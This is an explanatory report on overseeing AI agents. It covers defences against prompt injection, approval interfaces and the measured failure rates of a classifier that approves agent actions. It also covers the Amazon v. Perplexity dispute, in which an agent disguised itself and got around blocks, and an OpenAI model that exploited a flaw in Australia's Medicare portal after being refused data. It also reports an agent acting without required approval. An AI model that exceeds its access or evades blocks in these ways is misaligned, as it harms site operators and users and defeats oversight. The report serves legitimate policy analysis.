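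Wrongly blocked actions add up over a long task, just as an agent's own errors do. Kaptein and colleagues define the goal as completing as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations under a fixed budget. An engine could meet any such budget by blocking every action, but it would then complete no work.

The path rule also misses information carried from one task to the next. Suppose the agent saves a summary of the contract in its notes, and the next day, during a new task, reads the notes and writes to the supplier. The new path doesn't include the contract, so the rule doesn't apply. To prevent this, the company would have to attach the restriction to the summary. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another, and Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of the second agent's record should return to the first.

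### Separating instructions from data

A path rule would have been too broad a defense against EchoLeak. Copilot normally reads outside mail and private files and then answers, so banning that sequence would block much of what people use it for. Several designs therefore track which text influences which action.

CaMeL is the best known of them. Sharma and Grossman summarise it as two language models combined with taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. If the purchasing agent has to confirm a supplier's delivery date, the plan is to find the supplier's email, extract the date and reply. Text planted in that email may produce a wrong date, but it cannot add a step that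 attaches the contract.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking in which some of the material contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a provable guarantee of security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap is likely to vary with the task. The design is poorly suited to a request such as "do what the supplier asks in her last email", because the next steps depend on text that the planning model must not follow.

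Another system, ACE, first makes an abstract plan and then checks the concrete version against rules on where information may flow. FIDES labels each piece of data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust it. In the contract example, a summary would keep the contract's confidentiality label, and a rule could block an email containing the summary but allow the agent to send the delivery date. The rule would still apply to the next day's task, as long as the label stays with the saved file.

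Microsoft made FIDES available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) contrasts FIDES with the two defences it finds in most agents, a warning in the system prompt and a homemade list of permitted actions, and claims that neither is deterministic. This is true of the warning, but a list that the harness enforces gives the same answer every time. Such a list still ignores where the data came from.

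Guda and colleagues describe a simpler kind of separation. In their deployment, software extracted the required fields from customers' documents and passed only those fields to the model. This would remove most planted text, but they note that an attacker can still put a crafted value into one of the fields. The approach suits forms, where the company knows in advance which fields it needs. It is harder to apply to an inbox, because the useful part of an email may be anywhere in it.

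### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

Many wrong actions fall within an agent's permissions. Sharma and Grossman mention an agent that has to fit a meeting into a calendar and does so by deleting other events. AC4A blocks the deletion only if the agent lacks write permission, which it may need to enter the new meeting. They state that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot ensure that it takes the correct action.

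Narrower permissions reduce the problem. The calendar agent could be allowed to create events but not to change or delete them, though it could still book the meeting with the wrong person or at the wrong time.

The purchasing agent might likewise accept a 10% price increase because the supplier's email called it "already agreed". The recipient is on the list, the agent has permission to write, and it has not opened the contract. CaMeL would keep the email from adding a new step, but if the employee asked the agent to confirm the supplier's current price, the wrong price would pass through as an ordinary value. A limit on price increases would catch the mistake if someone had thought to set one beforehand. Otherwise, only a person who knows what the company had agreed to pay could spot it.

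## Screens, approval requests and stop controls in 22 agent systems

An employee can catch the purchasing agent's mistake only if the user interface shows her the new price in time and lets her stop the message. Feng and colleagues propose that governments regulate agents' screens and controls directly, as they already do for marketing emails and websites.

The researchers analysed 22 agent systems to find out which controls exist. Each system had to be publicly available or documented, let the user interact with it continuously, work in several steps and use tools. The sample includes commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Cursor as well as research prototypes. Three of the researchers divided up the systems, read the papers, watched demonstrations and tried the software where they could. They took screenshots of individual controls, labelled each by its function and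 grouped similar ones, which produced six design patterns. This method works well for cataloguing what designers have tried, but not for measuring how common each pattern is, because the researchers selected the systems by hand and report no counts.

### What each pattern requires of the system

The interface shows the agent's thoughts, plans and actions as a series of steps, so the harness has to record every tool call as it happens. Some systems also let the user edit the plan before work starts, so the plan has to be a separate document that the agent follows.

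Control transfer lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it. A stop button needs a harness that tracks which actions have finished and determines whether to abort, complete or undo one that is half done. A takeover also needs an environment that both the user and the agent can operate, such as the browser in OpenAI's Operator.

In watch mode, which applies to sensitive pages such as a bank's website, the agent continues only while the user directly supervises it. The agent also collects less information; Operator and ChatGPT Agent, for example, pause their regular screenshots. Watch mode depends on the system recognising sensitive pages. If it misses one, the agent continues unsupervised, and if it flags too many pages, the user has to keep returning to supervise.

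Users can set custom rules for when the agent must ask for their approval. These rules must override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions, and the system must reject harmful rules, such as one that turns off a built-in safeguard.

Many agents store preferences and guesses about their users. For users to correct this information, the system must keep it as separate, readable entries, and deleted entries must stop influencing later actions. A system that stored the information only in the model's parameters could not let users correct it this way.

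*Visible sandboxes.* If an agent can use a command line, the interface shows that it is working in a sandbox, along with the sandbox's condition, such as its age and any sign of activity leaking out. This requires monitoring that can detect a leak, and a poor measure would be misleading. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package service, so a display based only on the sandbox's direct connections would probably have shown no problem.

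### Unsubscribe links and consent banners

Feng and colleagues argue that a law about a visible control also changes the system behind it, because the control has to work. Their precedents include laws in the US, UK, EU and Canada that require marketing emails to offer a way to unsubscribe. An unsubscribe link works only if the sender keeps a list of people who have opted out and checks it before each mailing.

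Consent banners are a less encouraging precedent. European and Californian privacy laws require websites to offer choices about personal data, but some banners use "dark patterns", designs that steer people into decisions they did not intend. Feng and colleagues conclude that regulators should work with designers and test required controls on real users, in case the controls backfire.

Of the two precedents, the unsubscribe link is easier for a user to check than the cookie banner. Someone who unsubscribes will notice if the mail keeps coming, but a visitor who refuses tracking usually cannot tell whether it has stopped. Stop buttons and editable memory resemble the unsubscribe link, since a tester can press the button or delete an entry and see what the agent does next. Displayed reasoning is closer to the banner, because the user cannot compare the text with the process that led the model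 to its action. Feng and colleagues caution that the two may not match. They want government institutes and evaluators such as METR to verify that required controls work.

Feng and colleagues would first regulate the patterns that developers have least reason to offer. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few report on the health of a sandbox. They would eventually regulate the popular patterns too, because a developer might otherwise remove one for convenience or under market pressure.

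*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four others ran autonomously with no documented stop control. Five offered some form of watch mode. On some business platforms, administrators could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, so a missing entry may mean poor documentation rather than a missing control.

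### Watching without checking

A user can watch an agent and still miss its mistakes. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to Tesla's driver assistance, where drivers may keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed visibly, and in others it contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, one described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mainly of replies such as "yes" or "this did not work, fix this", which would look like active supervision in a log.

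Showing users more of an agent's reasoning does not necessarily help. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the on-screen reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One felt that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

Requests for approval create a similar problem called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not prove inattention, because most requests concern routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents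 and only 3% of individual actions, which suggests they examine plans more closely.

Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let nearly anything run.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a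 technology news site, plays down the increase in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Frequent interruptions therefore do not establish that experienced users are catching dangerous actions.

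### A model that approves the actions

Anthropic's auto mode is an alternative to approval requests in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. Actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, skip this check. A fast filter initially allows or blocks every other action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model examines that action again with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the decision, and text planted on a web page does not reach the reviewing model directly.

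After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several measurements of how often auto mode fails to stop a dangerous action.

| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
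| Attacks devised with Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the system | 7% |

The cases in the first row are the closest to ordinary mistakes, but there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

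The study with paid testers compared auto mode with people. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They rejected only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%.

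If an agent makes ten wrong attempts that would each cost $500, the expected loss is $4,320 at the testers' rate and $550 at auto mode's rate. The real difference may be smaller, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic designed the comparison and also sells the product.

Anthropic's evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

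In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic had removed a control from the default setting, as Feng and colleagues had feared a developer would, but it had evidence that the control was working poorly. A law requiring approval for every action would have blocked the change.

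Anthropic opposes such laws because it considers it too early to prescribe particular forms of interaction. It would rather ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. This approach is compatible with much of what Feng and colleagues propose, since nobody can intervene without a working stop control. The disagreement is mainly about approval requests, where a rule requiring an approval button could not ensure that people read the request.

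### Constant requests or opaque approval

Users can see and turn off auto mode in Claude Code. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found less visible forms of automatic approval elsewhere. They surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, 20 described in papers and one open-source project, and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

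The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval often or to make decisions automatically, in ways users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat required approval for every action that had a permission setting. The researchers found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval required in ordinary chat.

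In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "needs approval". The call was recorded as not requiring approval, and Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, the researchers could not withdraw access to a folder from within the app after granting it. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to all tools at once.

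Michael and Roesner could not see the companies' code, and the products may have changed since. Their examples still illustrate why a regulator would have to test a control as well as look for it on the screen.

Academic proposals do better on some points, but none of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner examined had all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and deterministic enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed. A user who grants access for one task may therefore have to choose between a research system that enforces permissions reliably and a commercial product that lets her change or revoke them.

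### Autonomy as a design decision

Another proposal regulates how much an agent involves its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They distinguish this from the model's capability and the agent's range of tools. A highly capable agent can stop for approval before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. The framework has five levels, illustrated here with an agent that helps buy office chairs.

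| Level | User's role | Buying the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the purchase and asks the agent to summarise an offer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on a shared plan, and the user can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which features matter to her |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks an offer and asks her to confirm the order |
| 5 | Observer | The agent places the order, and she can only read its log or shut it off |

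The model, tools and task can be the same in every row, so a developer could reduce the risk by choosing a lower level, without waiting for a better model.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates based on this scale. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an independent body, along with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later changed the tools or the environment, it would have to renew the certificate, although minor changes could go through a faster procedure. The general assistant that gained a payment tool would need a new certificate, even though the change created no new duties under the EU's AI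 Act.

The proposal determines an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a person or another AI system approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. In later rounds the helper also gives feedback and then shares the work, until the agent reaches the required rate.

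This test can fail to distinguish restraint from lack of ability. An agent that stops to ask for approval will fail the first round, but so will one that never asks and makes mistakes. If a developer gives the error-prone agent a better model, it may pass without help and move up to level 5, although its design has not changed. Records of the help each agent requested would reveal some of these cases.

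A certificate also describes the role the developer intended, which may differ from what the user does. A user who approves every request without reading it is close to being an observer, even if the agent is certified at level 4. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this rubber-stamping as an open question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that descriptions of users' roles overlook how demanding each role is. An approver has to follow the agent's plan, remember its earlier actions and foresee the consequences of the next one, and current interfaces do little to help.

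Supervision can also start before an approval request and continue after it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. A single level does not show which of these a user performs.

### Agents without a user, and people without a screen

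Rules on user interfaces have little effect when nobody is watching. In six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which completes the task without human involvement. Claude Code can also run without an interface. If auto mode repeatedly blocks its actions during such a run, the software ends the process because there is no user to prompt.

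Agents are commonly used without human involvement. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none, so at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human involved. The share with a human was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

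Even when a user is paying full attention, rules on the user interface protect outsiders only as far as the user chooses to protect them. If the purchasing agent reveals one supplier's confidential prices to another, the first supplier is harmed, but only the purchasing company has an approval screen. Its employee may miss the problem or approve the message because it helps her negotiate.

Outsiders may not know they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this to users or third parties by default. The business platforms generally left disclosure to the companies that deploy the agents.

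## Amazon v. Perplexity: who may let an agent into a website

A website can decide whether to admit an agent only if it knows the agent is there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. The customers had asked for the agent's help, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may legally enter online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

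### What Comet did in customers' accounts

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to find or buy something. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. In the version the appeals court considered, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) identifies as decisive.

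Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) alleges that Perplexity was then placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon found the agent from Perplexity's Comet browser in customers' accounts, and the browser was identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

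In its letter of 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agents in the store and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon argued that Comet put customers' data at risk, citing reports that attackers could hijack the agent or trick it with phishing emails. It also complained that the agent might miss the best price and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that customers' credentials stayed on their own devices (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). It accused Amazon of wanting to exclude agents because they do not look at advertising.

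### The customer's permission and Amazon's refusal

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA, passed in 1986, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. A company can sue if a violation causes it at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The customer controls her account and Amazon controls the servers, so both could claim the right to authorise an agent.

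Four earlier decisions point in different directions.

| Decision | What the court held | Bearing on Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | A platform can revoke a company's access even if users shared their passwords with it | Amazon's main precedent, since it had told Perplexity to stop |
| Van Buren v. United States (2021) | A person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits areas, not by misusing information she may see | Helps Perplexity, since customers may open their own accounts |
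| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Collecting public data is not access without authorisation | Of limited help, because Amazon accounts need a password |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | A browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer did not access Meta's servers | Helps Perplexity, although Comet's agent also acts |

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied the Power Ventures rule to AI agents. Amazon argued that the agent itself sent and received the traffic, even if it passed through a customer's computer. Perplexity answered that building a browser and responding automatically to its users did not amount to intentionally accessing Amazon's servers. IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* supports Perplexity's legal position but not its conduct. It argues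 that after Van Buren the CFAA does not cover breaches of contractual rules, and that Comet enters an account only after a legitimate customer has logged in.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and the customers' consent could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

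At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. On 4 August the panel lifted the injunction, holding instead that the customer accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as her tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and software is not a person. Companies do count as persons under the definition the court cited, so it mattered that Perplexity's own servers had not contacted Amazon's.

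The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading of the law could have made people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

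The ruling leaves open whether a customer can authorise Perplexity to access Amazon's computers against Amazon's wishes. The court did not need to decide this if Perplexity did not access them. Power Ventures still stands, and it could cover an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a website directly. A developer may therefore improve its legal position by routing the same clicks through the customer's computer, although a mistaken order or a planted instruction would harm the customer equally either way.

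The panel also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, what that means for customers, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. Contract claims can be effective. After hiQ succeeded on the anti-hacking law, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

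### The case in December 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

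Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported that the judge had dismissed some of the claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. If the mobile version reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the appeals court's main reason for protecting the company would not apply to that version.

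The lawsuit therefore continues. The March injunction has been lifted, and there is no final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law. When a claim survives a request for dismissal, the court has decided only that it could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges.

### Names, signatures and delegated authority

Perplexity could have identified the Assistant with a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website, but it declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Such a string is weak evidence of a program's identity, because any program can send the string that Chrome uses.

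A signed request is harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator published. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works this way. The signature shows which operator sent the request and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way, but not that a customer agreed to anything.

For that, the agent needs a delegated credential, which names both the customer and the agent and states what the agent may do and until when. If the customer instead gives the agent her password or lets it use her open session, the store sees only her name and cannot give the agent narrower rights than hers.

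Alan Chan and colleagues describe such measures in their 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define infrastructure as shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with the rest of the world, including identifiers, ways of tying an agent to a person or company, and separate channels for agent traffic. A store with such a channel can slow or close it when agents misbehave, while people continue to use the ordinary website. One way to build an entrance for agents is WebMCP, a software library that lets a website list its functions as tools (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026, *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*).

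Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy printer paper for at most $40 from a store that supports all of this. The store could check the order as follows:

1. It receives the order through its agent channel, together with the agent's identifier, a signature and the delegated credential.
2. It verifies the signature and confirms that the request is recent and new, so that nobody can resend an old copy.
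3. It looks up whether it admits this agent at all.
4. It checks that the credential names this customer and this agent, and that it has neither expired nor been withdrawn.
5. It compares the order with the permission. Paper for $32 passes, while a printer for $90 fails.
6. If something is unusual, such as a new delivery address, it asks the customer through its own app and not through the agent.
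7. It accepts the order and records both names, which matters later if someone disputes the purchase.

If the store ties the credential to the agent's key, a thief who copies the credential fails at step 4. For step 5, the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents, provides two documents, an Intent Mandate recording what the person asked for and a Cart Mandate recording what the agent has chosen. Comparing them would catch the printer, but not poor paper under $40 that the agent picked because of text planted in a product review.

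The checks amount to an intersection of three sets:

Allowed actions = what the customer may do ∩ what she has delegated ∩ what the store lets agents do

Suppose a customer may view her orders, buy goods and change her password, and she delegates the first two to an agent. If the store lets agents view orders but not buy, the agent may only view orders. Amazon has in effect permitted Perplexity's agent no actions at all. Better credentials can enforce that decision precisely, but they don't determine whether Amazon is entitled to make it.

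Signatures also work better for agents that run on the operator's own servers, where the operator can keep the secret key safe. An agent inside a browser would need a key on each customer's computer, where the customer or malware could copy it. Running the agent in the customer's browser helped Perplexity in court, but it makes the agent harder to identify reliably.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on part of the problem, the identity and authorisation of agents. The project would show how organisations can apply existing standards such as OAuth, a common way to grant software limited access to an account. It is aimed mainly at companies that use agents in their own systems. These companies can issue every credential themselves, but an online store has to judge agents from developers it may never have dealt with.

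### Why an agent might hide

Most products in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index have no documented practice of identifying themselves as agents by default. Developers have little reason to identify their agents if websites usually respond by blocking them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a store blocks every agent that identifies itself, and detects and blocks 60% of those that don't. An unidentified agent would then get in 40% of the time. If the store instead admitted 80% of identified agents, developers would do better to identify them, even without a law requiring it.

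A store may be able to block an agent without the agent's cooperation, as Amazon did with Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a message that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, but still recognised enough of Muse's traffic to block it.

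Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that the agent runs in a secure virtual machine and asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta could have a weaker defence under the anti-hacking law than Perplexity had, because Meta's own computers would be contacting Amazon.

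### Doubao and the apps on a phone

A Chinese dispute over a phone assistant ended much faster, without a court ruling. In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. System permissions let the assistant read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps, so it did not need their APIs. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out when the assistant operated it. Other major apps, including Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, also obstructed the assistant. Tencent attributed the WeChat problem to existing security measures and denied taking special action.

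ByteDance first switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted it in banking and payment apps and in some games, and stopped it from collecting rewards meant for human users. The phone's owner and manufacturer had agreed to the assistant, but the app companies could still make it unusable. As with Amazon, their security concerns are hard to separate from their commercial interests. An agent that reads the whole screen can see bank balances and one-time passwords, which gives a bank good reason to refuse it. But Tencent and Alibaba also develop AI assistants that compete with Doubao.

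### Security, competition and the right to refuse

A store has legitimate reasons to control agents, because it has to deal with fraudulent orders and returns and cannot inspect the software in a customer's browser. The customer may not know much about that software either. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it recorded which websites they visited after they had switched that collection off (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). The allegation is unproven, but a customer's consent means less if the agent's settings do not work as described.

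Security concerns explain requiring agents to identify themselves better than they explain banning all agents. Amazon could require signed requests and limited credentials, and block the agents that cause trouble. Excluding even agents that meet those conditions needs another reason, and Amazon has a commercial one. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that Amazon builds its own shopping agents, and that rival agents could send buyers to other stores and reduce its advertising revenue. In the short term a ban costs Amazon little, because most people still use agents to research products rather than buy them.

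Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it argues need a restaurant's agreement before taking its orders. But Amazon's own "Buy For Me" feature, which identifies itself when it shops at other companies' websites, lets brands opt out rather than asking them first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been more open to outside agents than the lawsuit might suggest. In April he criticised their mistakes with prices but mentioned talks with their developers about an arrangement that would work for everyone. Being able to refuse agents access strengthens Amazon's position in those talks.

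The outcome affects more than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief to the appeals court that journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that, like Comet, depend on users sharing access to their accounts. If such access counted as hacking whenever a platform refused permission, the platform could shut out people who investigate it. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon.

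Goldman thinks that if every website could impose binding conditions on entry, people would risk legal trouble through ordinary browsing. But he also thinks operators need some power to exclude visitors so they can block hostile traffic, even though they will claim more power than they need.

A middle course would let a large platform refuse agents that hide their identity, exceed their credentials or cause measurable harm, but require it to hold its own agents to the same conditions. Competition law suits this rule better than anti-hacking law, because a competition authority could examine the platform's market power and the terms it gives its own products. A small shop with many competitors could reasonably keep a wider right to refuse, since a customer who wants to use an agent can easily buy elsewhere.

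## The Australian Medicare portal: logs and notice after an agent's access

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that gives researchers aggregate figures. Services Australia, which runs the site and Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, learned of the intrusion twelve weeks later, and only because OpenAI wrote to it. Amazon, by contrast, recognised Perplexity's agent in its store and objected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the Medicare break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

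### From a question about skin medicines to a hearing

OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which also refused it some information. It found that the portal's server would run commands sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The model used this flaw to read program files and settings, list other files and write a small test file.

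Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the weeks that followed from emails and text messages that the government later released.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal (early on 19 June in eastern Australia) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 55 |
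| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 89 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 98 |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes a fuller account | 102 |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answers questions in parliament | 110 |
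| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of correspondence | 158 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the email nine days after it arrived. Its wording may have contributed to the delay, because "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" could describe a flaw that nobody had yet used.

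Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The emailed notice was still inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

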